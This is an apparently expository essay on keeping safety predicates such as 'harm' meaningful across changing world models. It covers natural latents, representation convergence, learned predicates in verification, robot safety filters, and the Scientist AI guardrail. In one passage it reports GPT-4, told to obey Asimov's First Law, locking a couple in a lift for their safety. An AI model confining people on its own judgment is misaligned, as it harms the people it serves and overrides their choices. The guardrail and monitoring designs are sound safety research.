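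A shift can reveal such a gap by separating things that the old model did not distinguish. The online discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* gives an example. Suppose a surgical robot could replace a pet dog's body with its exact mirror image. Every organ would work, and an autopsy would find nothing wrong. But the dog's molecules would be mirror images too, so it could not live on any food on Earth and would soon starve. In a model that ignores the handedness of molecules, the original and mirrored dogs have the same state, so the question of whether the mirrored dog is healthy never comes up. Once the model records handedness, somebody has to decide whether "healthy" describes the condition of the body or its ability to live in its surroundings, which had always gone together before.

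If the robot mirrors a diamond instead, the diamond is still in the vault and nobody minds. The geometrical change is the same in both cases, and whether it matters depends on what people want from dogs and diamonds, so no comparison of the old and new models could show that it matters for the dog and not for the diamond.

*Implications of automated ontology identification* casts doubt on the idea that an algorithm could safely extend human concepts by itself. Suppose an algorithm learns from easy cases, says "yes" only when "yes" is correct, and always settles at least one new case. Feeding its answers back in as examples would seem to keep extending the concept, perhaps to every case, even though the easy examples contained no information about what people value in the hard ones. The paper acknowledges that this argument doesn't prove safe extension is impossible. Several commenters replied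 that repetition cannot create information, so the process must stop somewhere, and that a useful algorithm could leave the remaining cases unlabelled. Both sides can agree that the old examples don't settle every new distinction.

An undetermined case can also prompt a change of ontology. After egg donation became possible, for example, a hospital's records needed two variables for "mother" where one had been enough, one for the genetic mother and one for the woman who gives birth. A program can use these variables to distinguish the two women, but someone still has to decide which of them the rule "notify the mother" applies to.

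Part of the search for such decisions could be automated. After each revision, a program could list short definitions that agreed with a predicate on every old state, and look for new states on which they disagree. For "the second cell", it would return "one step from the left end" and "two steps from the right end", and the cells where they conflict. The list would include only distinctions that the new model represents, so a model without molecular handedness would still classify the mirrored dog as healthy.

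## Are there concepts that every accurate world model must share?

If a safety predicate depended only on variables that every accurate world model must contain, engineers could replace the model without deciding again what the predicate means. The natural abstraction hypothesis offers some hope that such variables exist. It holds that very different minds in the same environment tend to arrive at roughly the same concepts, because the environment makes those concepts useful. Wentworth discussed the idea as part of a research plan in episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), and later proved theorems about it with David Lorell.

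The hypothesis faces a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions using completely different internal variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out which variables avoid this problem.

### Two agents with the same predictions

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both predict two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as the states of two parts of a container of gas. Alice's model explains them with a latent variable A, and Bob's with a latent variable B. Wentworth and Lorell assume two things:

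- Agreement on observables: both models give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
- Mediation: in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent variable. Someone who knows its value learns nothing more about one observable from the other.

Alice wants to be sure that A is a function of B, whatever latent variable Bob happens to use. Anyone who knew B could then work out A, so every predicate defined on A would have an exact translation into Bob's model. Alice can be sure of this if and only if A meets a further condition:

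- Redundancy: each observable alone determines A. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both redundancy and mediation. Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, any small region gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and the estimates from different regions are almost the same. Once the temperature is known, the exact motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no information about the motion in a distant one.

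This explains why de Blanc's agent, which has to keep a room at a certain temperature, need not lose its goal when it switches to a model based on quantum physics. If the new model predicts both halves of the room as accurately as the old one did and accounts for how they are related, it must contain the information that determines the temperature. A pharmacy's rule that a vaccine must stay below 8 °C should also carry over to the new model.

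### Why the translation must exist

The central theorem states that any variable that mediates between the observables determines any variable that is redundant across them. With two observables, the exact case has a short proof:

1. Suppose that B mediates between X₁ and X₂, and that A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
2. Fix a value of B. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
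3. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies.
4. So each value of B allows only one value of A, which makes A a function of B.

For the converse, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob could use X₁ itself as the latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He could also use X₂. The guarantee must hold whichever variable Bob chooses, so A must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. Without further assumptions about Bob, no other kind of variable has this guarantee. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two are the same variable under different labels.

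Real variables rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorems also have an approximate form, with errors measured in bits of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin flip has one bit, and an outcome known in advance has none.

In the paper's worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because the two medians differ only about 2% of the time, and the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The theorem's error bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, so the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

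Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to one half. Like the pharmacy's cut-off for harm, "mostly heads" sets a threshold on a continuous quantity, and models that share the quantity can still disagree about cases near the threshold. The figure of 0.058 is an average over all possible coins. If Carol met only fair coins, the uncertainty would be about one bit, however often she flipped them.

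### What both agents have to agree on

An exact natural latent requires that the observables always satisfy f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) and have no other dependence on each other. Many ordinary words presuppose a connection of this kind. Suppose X₁ records whose genes a child carries and X₂ records who gave birth. Before egg donation, both records identified the same woman, so either was enough to determine who "the mother" was, but with egg donation they can identify different women.

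A break like this may barely affect the error. Suppose one birth in 1,000 involves a donated egg, which could have come from any of a million women. The birth record then leaves about 0.03 bits of uncertainty about the genetic mother, roughly half the figure for Carol's coin. By this measure "mother" is still a very good approximate natural latent, even though the error includes every birth in which two women could be called the mother.

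Before the first egg donation, Alice and Bob might both have given births from donated eggs a probability of zero. The theorem would then guarantee a translation that is correct with probability 1, but such a translation can take any value in cases with a probability of zero, so the guarantee would not have covered these births. Unforeseen cases can also introduce new observables. Once chemists can measure the handedness of molecules, a model that predicts these measurements and one that leaves them out agree only about the older observables, and the theorem applies only to those.

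Alice and Bob must also divide what they observe in the same way, and different divisions can pick out different variables. A hospital could divide its records by ward, by day or by instrument:

- If a contaminated batch of saline has reached two wards, comparing the wards brings out the contamination.
- Comparing one patient's records from Monday and Friday brings out what lasts, such as a chronic disease.
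- Comparing the blood tests and monitor readings from a single morning brings out the patient's condition at the time.

A rule about patients' health might reasonably refer to any of these. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

Some observables have no natural latent. Suppose a nurse's note and a monitor are each right 80% of the time about whether a patient is in pain, and their errors are independent. Pain mediates between them, but neither determines it. No other variable meets both conditions either. All four combinations of note and monitor can occur, so the only variable that each determines on its own is a constant, and a constant cannot explain why they usually agree.

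More data can solve this problem. With 500 notes and 500 readings, either set would reveal the pain with near certainty. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into a few large blocks like these, because their error bound grows with the number of observables. But a robot judging a single handover may have only one note and one reading.

### A shared centre without a shared boundary

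Suppose engineers measure 1,000 people and divide them at random into two groups of 500. The two groups will have almost the same averages and spreads, so these statistics are an approximate natural latent, and any model that explains what the groups have in common will contain them. Wentworth and Lorell give the similar example of a biased die, where the first 500 rolls and the next 500 give nearly the same estimate of the bias.

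The statistics describe the cluster but not where it ends. For a single measurement x with average μ and spread σ, a predicate might count something as human if

|x − μ| ≤ cσ

Two accurate models will share μ and σ, but the data from 1,000 clear cases don't determine c. With many measurements, somebody must also decide how much to weight each one. Brain tissue in a dish matches people perfectly in its genes but hardly at all in shape or behaviour, and the averages don't determine which of these matters.

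A natural latent can also be coarser than the concept people started with. Wentworth and Lorell now rely on latents that the observables determine, at least approximately, but earlier they also used a looser kind. In an example from the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the temperature of a room affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person has goose pimples. If both depend on the same threshold, each reveals everything the other could about the temperature, which is only the side of the threshold it is on. If the mirror and the skin respond at different temperatures, they no longer determine a common variable when the temperature is between those two points.

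Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind also exists, with comparable error. Their August 2025 proof contained an invalid step that they could not repair, and a new proof followed a year later. The result makes natural latents easier to find, but it does not move the threshold to where a rule's author might want it.

Philosophers call a related difficulty the disjunction problem. If something in a network activates for horses and also for cows at dusk, it could represent "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "horse, or cow at dusk" and always be right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this problem against attempts to infer a common reality from the similarity of networks. A second network that responds identically does not help decide between the two descriptions.

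### The pharmacy's three words

"Controlled substance" comes closest to being a natural latent. The molecular structure of a pure compound is a natural latent across two samples from the same vial, since either sample reveals it. The legal part of the term also fits surprisingly well. Every current copy of the drug schedule contains the same list, so anyone who wants to predict what pharmacists, police officers and courts will do has a reason to represent it. A category can therefore be a natural latent without being a natural kind. But the copies share only the current list, which does not settle whether yeast that makes morphine is covered.

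The genome is a very good natural latent for "human", because nearly every cell contains it, and either a blood sample or a cheek swab can identify the species. But brain tissue in a dish also has a human genome, so a rule about whom to protect needs a variable that also shows up in a person's body and behaviour. The word "human" causes little trouble in a hospital because genes, body and behaviour lead to the same classification for almost everyone there, but they conflict for the tissue and for a brain-dead patient on a ventilator.

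"Harm" is the weakest candidate for a shared concept. Physical injury is a plausible approximate natural latent, since a broken leg shows up in a scan, in the way the patient walks and in what the patient says. The medical records of the patient whom a drug has made content and unambitious also agree with what that patient says, so there may well be a natural latent across them. Every accurate model would then share it, but its value would not settle whether the drug had done harm.

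Harm as the formal definitions measure it has the further problem that it is generally not a natural latent. Redundancy requires that observable outcomes determine the latent, but the example of two treatments with the same survival rate showed that they do not determine harm, however much data the hospital collects.

### Do trained networks converge?

The theorems describe ideal reasoners. Wentworth and Lorell cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and three colleagues, as evidence that real systems behave similarly. The paper proposes that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when some learn from text and others from images. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) gives two possible reasons. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and the more tasks a network has to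 perform, the fewer internal arrangements will work for all of them.

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes for that input. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to the image's own caption. Then they counted how many of those ten captions belonged to the ten images. More capable language models matched the vision models better.

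The strongest evidence for convergence comes from networks that all read text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for translating one text model's representations into another's. The method learns a common space from a million passages for each model, with no passage appearing in both sets. A translation must resemble the target model's own output, and translating it back must recover the original. For most pairs of models, more than 90% of translations were closer to the target model's representation of the same passage than to any other of the 8,192 candidates.

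The evidence for agreement between text and image models is weaker. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of Huh and colleagues with far more images. In a small collection, a vision model and a language model may agree on the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car because the collection contains few other cars. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. For one such pair of models, the share of matching neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 samples to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of two text models or two image models kept a share of 0.35 to 0.62.

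When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the agreement between text and images stayed stable. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Longer captions improved the agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Among the 55 language models tested, the newer ones stopped getting closer to the vision models as their reasoning scores rose, although all of these comparisons used a single family of vision models.

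None of this contradicts the theorems, because their guarantee applies only to agents that predict the same observables, and an image and its caption are different observables. Two text models or two vision models agree much better than one of each, as one would expect if natural latents mattered.

Some of the reported convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. They estimated this effect by shuffling which caption belonged to which image, and corrected for it in 204 pairs of vision and language models. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability dropped from 0.86 to 0.45 for one widely used measure of overall similarity, but stayed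 near 0.85 for the share of matching neighbours.

Shared architecture can also produce similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 after training.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly agree on which items are related, both within small neighbourhoods and across the whole collection. They agree much less on exact distances. A predicate's cut-off, such as c, is a distance, so a cut-off set in one network's representation may not separate cases in the same way in another's, even if both networks put the same cases close together.

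Abstract words may be harder still. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026) tested 15,455 analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", using words for text models and averaged photographs for vision models. Every text model ranked the right answer in its top ten more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time. The paper attributes the gap largely to concepts that pictures capture badly, such as countries, and harm is at least as hard to photograph as a country.

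### Agreement on unfamiliar cases

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained world models to predict what happens in five simulated environments, giving each model a different ready-made vision network. The parts that made the predictions grew more alike during training if their vision networks were transformers, the design behind most current AI models. In a model with an older type of vision network, that part remained different from the others.

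Li and colleagues then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with small trained adapters between them. In one navigation task, these hybrids reached the goal in 72–90% of attempts. In a harder task, the rate ranged from 0 to 64% depending on which models they combined. So even in simple simulated environments, the shared structure is not always enough to plan with.

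The translation method of Jha and colleagues, trained on ordinary questions and encyclopedia text, became much less reliable when applied to hospital records. For one pair of models, the share of correct matches fell from 95% to 8%. The correct record still ranked about 346th out of 8,192 on average, so the translation usually landed in the right region. But patients' records resemble one another, and a rule about harm has to distinguish between patients with nearly identical records.

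The pharmacy's drug rule would depend on models of molecules, which can converge even when they are inaccurate. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On materials like those in their training data, the accurate models had similar representations, while the inaccurate ones differed from the accurate ones and from each other. On large molecules unlike anything most of them had seen, nearly all the models performed poorly, yet their representations became more alike by some measures, because they all left out the same important information. Agreement among models about a new compound therefore doesn't establish that they have found a concept every accurate model would share, since they may all be missing the same information.

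## Can the predicate be learned from examples or left in ordinary language?

Nobody has written a definition of harm that handles every case, and nothing guarantees that accurate world models will share one. Engineers can avoid defining harm by training a network on cases that people have labelled and using its output as the predicate, or by leaving "harm" in ordinary language and having an AI system estimate the probability that the word applies.

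### A network inside a formal rule

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the method of placing a learned predicate inside a formal rule. Their example is a self-driving car that must slow down when a stop sign appears ahead. To state this rule in terms of camera pixels, someone would have to describe every position, shape and angle in which a stop sign can appear. Instead, they train a separate "specification network" g to detect stop signs. If f is the network that drives the car, the rule for every image x becomes:

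if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

A verifier can check this rule because both networks are mathematical functions:

1. It gives each artificial neuron in f and g a variable, with an equation that computes its value from the previous layer.
2. It adds the condition that g answers "yes" and f does not brake.
3. A solver searches for an image that satisfies all of these equations and conditions at once.
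4. If there is no such image, the rule holds for every possible image. Otherwise the solver returns an image that breaks the rule.

Xie and colleagues tried this on small networks that classify handwritten digits or German traffic signs, the latter shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. One rule required the main network to name a given sign or digit whenever the specification network detected it. The verifier proved the rule for every pair of traffic-sign networks. For digits, it found a counterexample in every run except one, which reached the time limit.

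Such a proof shows that two networks agree. If g fails to detect a stop sign behind a branch, the car may drive past it without breaking the rule, and if g never output "yes", any car would satisfy the rule. Networks trained on the same photographs may also miss the same signs. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data, preferably with a different design, and suggest that regulators could supply such networks.

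In the pharmacy example, doctors could label thousands of past patients as harmed or not harmed, and a network trained on their labels would replace the predicate Harmed. This is level 4 in Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking. One advantage over the written cut-off is that the network can use full scans and nurses' notes instead of a single number for health, so fewer different patients have identical inputs. It may also learn distinctions that doctors make in practice but could not put into a definition, much as children learn "chair" from examples.

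But many functions fit the same labels, and they can disagree about patients unlike any in the training data. Suppose none of the labelled patients had taken the drug that leaves people content but without their former ambitions. The network would still classify a patient who takes it, probably as "not harmed" because the patient's records resemble those of healthy people, even though no doctor has made that judgment.

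One precaution is to test whether an input is familiar. Xie and colleagues do this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The reconstruction error tends to be larger for inputs unlike the training data, so they add the condition "if the reconstruction error is small" to the front of a rule. The counterexamples for digits, which had looked like random noise, then looked like digits, making them far more useful to someone who wants to fix the network.

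The condition also exempts every unfamiliar input from the rule, so the robot needs other instructions for those inputs. The contented patient might well pass the test, since everything in the records is normal. The drug's effect on what the patient wants is new, but the records may not show it.

### A robot that learned what a spill is

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a learned predicate to control a real robot arm. The arm must handle an open bag of Skittles (small fruit sweets) without spilling any. Writing equations for how the sweets, the soft bag and the gripper interact would be very hard, even if the position of every sweet were known perfectly.

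The researchers recorded 1,300 sequences of the arm at work. In 1,000 it moved at random, in 150 a person made it pick up the bag safely, and in 150 the person spilled sweets. A world model learned from these to predict how the scene changes after each action. It represents the scene as a latent state z, a list of numbers that it computes from the camera images and the arm's position. The researchers then labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a small network ℓ to score safe states as positive and spills as negative.

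A spill is often unavoidable before it is visible, for example just after the arm has jerked up the closed end of the bag. The method therefore computes a second quantity from the first:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }

Here a is an action, z′ is the state that the world model predicts will follow, and E is the average over its predictions. V is negative if the sweets have already spilled or if no action is expected to prevent a spill. People only had to label spills, and V was computed from those labels and the world model's predictions. In a simulation where the arm must not knock over two blocks, ℓ detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks were down, but V turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

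The resulting safety filter lets a person or another program control the arm, but it checks each proposed action and takes over when V would fall below a small positive threshold. To test it, Nakamura and colleagues trained a bad controller that lifts the bag by its closed end. On its own, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15 runs, and only a single sweet in three of those. A good controller lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the extra safety did not come from blocking everything.

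The filter also worked on green and purple Skittles bags and on a black tablecloth, none of which were in its training data. On bags of M&Ms, which are stiffer and hold sweets of different weights, it failed to prevent spills for two of the three varieties tested. The researchers suspect that the vision part recognised the bags as similar, but that the world model had no basis for predicting how a stiff bag moves.

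A gap in the training data can also make the filter too cautious. In a simulated driving task, a world model was trained on data with no right turns, so the filter treated a crash as unavoidable from every position where only a right turn could prevent it.

Sweets on a table are plainly a spill, whatever their brand, so the failure with M&Ms was a wrong prediction and had nothing to do with open texture. A later paper, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), is about failures on inputs unlike the training data. Measuring a model's uncertainty makes sense for stiff bags, but it would help less if the arm tipped the sweets into a bowl that someone had placed beside the bag. The model might predict every sweet's path correctly, but ℓ would still have to be positive or negative, even though the people who labelled the images never considered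 whether filling a bowl is a spill.

The filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the computation of V may each contain errors. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution would give assurance only relative to the data used to build the world model and the classifier.

### Harm as an event with a probability

The other alternative is to treat harm as a binary event and estimate its probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) leaves open what counts as harm. It uses a variable H, which is 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, and a list of theories about how the world works, each of which gives a probability that H = 1 after a proposed action.

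They compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The average opinion may be wrong, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk is never below the correct member's. But a long list of theories will always contain an absurdly pessimistic one, so the method ignores theories that the evidence has made implausible.

Plausibility here is the Bayesian posterior. Each theory τ starts with a prior weight P(τ), and after the data D arrive its weight is proportional to P(τ) × P(D | τ), so theories that predicted the data well gain weight. The method ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction κ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. If κ is less than δ × P(τ*), where τ* is the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the highest risk among the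 theories kept. The argument is short:

1. If the data really come from τ*, the expected value of 1/P(τ* | D) never rises as data arrive.
2. The chance that this quantity ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of τ* never falls below δ × P(τ*).
3. That is more than κ, and all the weights together add up to 1, so the method always keeps τ*.
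4. The highest risk among the theories kept is then at least as high as the risk according to τ*.

If the true theory starts with 1% of the weight and the hospital wants 95% confidence, κ must be below 0.0005, so the method has to include even theories with about a two-thousandth of the weight. If the true theory is not on the list, the bound does not apply.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simple game in which an agent chooses among ten actions with unknown rewards, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a set limit. With a small κ, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With κ close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. Because the game defines harm exactly, the experiment tests caution about uncertain facts but doesn't address uncertainty about what "harm" means.

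### The Scientist AI guardrail

The 2024 paper names harm in ordinary language as an open problem and suggests representing its ambiguity as a probability distribution over formal interpretations. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop this suggestion into a design called Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates how probable statements in ordinary language are, given its training data. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens in the world after it answers, which is meant to keep it from acquiring its own goals.

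The training data separate facts from assertions. A measurement goes in as a fact, but a sentence from a website goes in as "this author wrote this on that date", and the Predictor has to estimate whether the sentence is true. The paper sets out requirements for converting text into this form but does not give a finished algorithm.

Designers describe the harm they want to avoid as an event H, in words. The paper leaves the choice of H to them and calls it a difficult normative question. Before the system releases an answer or lets another AI act, its guardrail compares the probability of H in two cases:

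increase in risk = max{ 0, logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold) }

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. If the increase reaches a chosen threshold, the system withholds the answer or blocks the action.

All of this depends on how the Predictor interprets the description of H. The paper requires "semantic coverage", meaning that the Predictor "does not confidently exclude the intended reading" of a statement unless the data rule it out. When words are ambiguous, the Predictor should spread its probability over several readings, so that a dangerous one still raises the estimated risk. The evidence for this is informal. Existing language models interpret language well, and a wrong reading should fit badly with paraphrases, translations and other statements about the same thing. The paper proposes tests of this kind for any actual system.

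The paper also proves a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose guarded use raises the risk of H by more than a set limit. Among Predictors with a similar training error, the bound takes the share that is dangerous before training begins and multiplies it by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. The paper argues that both numbers are small. For example, the guardrail might have to miss the danger 100 times per user for a mental-health chatbot to seriously harm 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each of these 10,000 mistakes and the mistakes were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

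Bengio and colleagues present this figure as an illustration and do not assume independence in the theorem. Independence clearly fails if "harm" is misread, since a Predictor that interpreted it as bodily injury could miss all 10,000 dangers at once. The semantic coverage assumption has to rule out such a misreading, because the theorem defines danger by the ideal posterior. If that posterior were itself based on a misreading of "harm", the resulting Predictor would not qualify as dangerous under the theorem.

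### Three readings of "harm"

Suppose the pharmacy robot is about to hand over the contentment drug, and the Predictor considers three readings of "the patient comes to harm". The numbers are invented.

| Reading of "harm" | Weight | Risk if the robot hands over the drug | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the body | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Suffering | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loss of what the patient wanted before treatment | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

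The weighted average risk is 0.099 with the drug and 0.01 without it. The logit is therefore 2.39 higher with the drug, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 blocks the handover, even though 90% of the weight is on readings under which it poses no danger. A guardrail using a formula that defined harm as bodily damage would have allowed it.

The result depends on the weights. If the third reading had a weight of 1% instead of 10%, the average risk with the drug would be 0.0189 and the increase 0.65, and the robot would hand over the drug. At this threshold, the third reading blocks the handover only if its weight is at least about 1.9%. If a more careful hospital lowered the threshold to 0.1, a weight of about 0.12% would be enough.

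Taking the most pessimistic credible reading, as the 2024 method does with theories, makes the exact weights less important. With κ = 0.005, a reading with a weight of 1% still counts, so the risk is 0.90 and the robot keeps the drug.

### When no reading was intended

These weights are supposed to be probabilities, so each should be the probability that something is true, most naturally that the hospital intended that reading when it wrote "harm". This makes sense for an ordinary ambiguity: if a nurse writes "bring the tablet", the robot can be 90% sure that she means a pill. But if "harm" is open-textured and the contented patient is an undetermined case, the hospital never chose between the readings, and the established use of the word doesn't settle which one is right. In that case, the 10% isn't the probability that anything is true.

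More data may not help either. For two readings r₁ and r₂, Bayes' rule gives

P(r₁ | D) / P(r₂ | D) = [ P(r₁) / P(r₂) ] × [ P(D | r₁) / P(D | r₂) ]

If both readings fit everything people have said and done so far, the last factor is 1, and the ratio of the weights keeps its starting value. The 2024 paper describes the same effect for two theories of what H means, "harm occurred" and "the records say that harm occurred". As long as the records are accurate, no observation favours either theory.

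The starting weights then decide the outcome. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours short descriptions. Whether the robot hands over the drug could therefore depend on how briefly someone can state the third reading, even though its length has no bearing on whether the patient comes to harm.

The Predictor's training data might include relevant writing, since people have written novels and philosophy about drugs that make everyone content. Such writing is part of how people use the word "harm", so it could legitimately shift the weights. It would not help with a case unlike anything people have discussed. An epistemicist could also accept the weights as they stand, because epistemicists believe "harm" has an exact boundary that nobody knows.

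The 2026 paper partly anticipates the problem. It allows only statements that are either true or false, and says its arguments about accuracy offer guarantees "for such determinate claims only". It excludes "Red is the best color" but allows "Yoshua prefers the color red over others". The hospital could similarly ask whether most of its doctors would say that the drug harms the patient. This question may have a definite answer even when the original one doesn't, but the robot's behaviour would then depend on which doctors the hospital asks and what they know about the drug.

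### Caution across readings

The best reply to the objection is that the system can act cautiously without a correct reading. If giving the drug counts as serious harm under one reasonable reading, the robot can withhold it without anyone deciding whether that reading is right. The weights would then represent how seriously to take each reading, and nobody would have to treat them as probabilities of a hidden fact.

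A guarantee can follow the same pattern. The hospital could require that the probabilities of bodily damage, suffering and the loss of former wishes each stay below the ceiling of one in ten thousand, instead of bounding the probability of "harm". Each term still has doubtful cases but is much more definite than "harm". The designers who map a piece of brain tissue to two states, one where it is human and one where it isn't, use the same strategy. An AI that works with ordinary language has an advantage here because it can come up with new readings when it meets a strange case, while a written formula covers only the readings its authors thought of.

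However, semantic coverage is too weak to ensure this kind of caution. It requires that the Predictor not exclude the intended reading, but an undetermined case has no intended reading. The Predictor could put all its weight on bodily damage and still meet the requirement. A better requirement would be that the Predictor not exclude any reading that established use leaves open. That is harder to test, because someone has to judge which readings are open.

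Caution across readings also assumes that withholding is safe. Bengio and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, but it often fails in a hospital. Suppose the patient is severely depressed, so that on the "suffering" reading the risk is 0.5 without the drug and 0.05 with it, while the other figures in the table stay the same. The average risk is now 0.111 if the robot hands over the drug and 0.157 if it does not, so the guardrail allows the handover. Using the most pessimistic reading for each action gives 0.90 with the drug and 0.5 without it, which favours withholding it, although neither choice is safe on every reading.

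Adding readings makes such conflicts more common. Giving a medicine almost always counts as harm on some reading, and so does refusing to give it. The agent in the game with explosions had a similar problem when its safeguard gave weight to too many theories.

### How often models disagree about the same rule

A rule in ordinary language needs an interpreter, and in current systems that is usually a language model. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. They told OpenAI's GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under this law, that the government had ordered everyone to stay indoors because of a deadly virus, and that a couple who seemed unaware of this wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4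 locked the couple in the lift for their own safety. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let them out, on the grounds that holding them longer might do more harm than good.

A test of disagreement used 56 rules from the published principles for Anthropic's model Claude and a sample of real conversations between people and chatbots. Five language models judged whether the chatbot's reply complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, the figure was above 85%. One of them required a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

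One dissenting model is enough to break a consensus, so even models that usually agree will often lack one. If each of the five models independently departed from a common answer 10% of the time, they would lack consensus in about 41% of cases. If each answered by coin toss, they would lack it in about 94%. For the two worst rules, then, the models reached consensus only slightly more often than they would have by tossing coins. They were open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, well behind the best systems of late 2026, which may agree more often.

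He and colleagues found two ways to reduce the disagreement. One was to tell every model to follow the same principle of interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly. On the five rules with the most disagreement, the models' judgments were least consistent, or close to it, when they were given no such instruction. The other was to reword the rule. They had one model judge cases under twelve different principles of interpretation and measured its inconsistency in bits of entropy, where 1 is an even split. For a rule that replies must "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty, the average entropy was 0.265. Rewording the rule to say that replies must not "promote or condone" them reduced the average to 0.027.

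The rewording suggests that much of the disagreement came from ambiguity about the rule's scope. A recipe for soup does nothing to oppose torture, so it complies with the original rule only if that rule does not require active opposition in every reply. The new version settles this, but it also drops a duty that the old one may have imposed. The ambiguity arises in ordinary conversations, and better drafting can remove it. The study is therefore strong evidence that a rule in ordinary language leaves important choices to whichever model interprets it, but it provides little evidence about open texture.

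He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended. All five models tended to read rules broadly unless told otherwise, though this varied by rule. A panel of models might therefore agree unanimously that the contentment drug harms the patient, or that it does not, simply because they all interpret "harm" the same way by default.

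## What should a system do when a predicate gives no answer?

A written formula, a trained network and a panel of language models will all classify the contented patient as harmed or not harmed by the drug, even if nothing settles which is correct. Designers can avoid this by letting a predicate return a third value, "undetermined". The robot then needs instructions for handling that value, and somebody has to decide the case afterwards.

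### A third value in the drug rule

The usual way of combining three truth values comes from the logician Stephen Kleene. It puts them in order, with false at the bottom, undetermined in the middle and true at the top:

- "A and B" takes the lower of the two values.
- "A or B" takes the higher.
- "Not A" swaps true and false, and leaves undetermined as it is.
- "Always A" takes the lowest value that A has at any moment.

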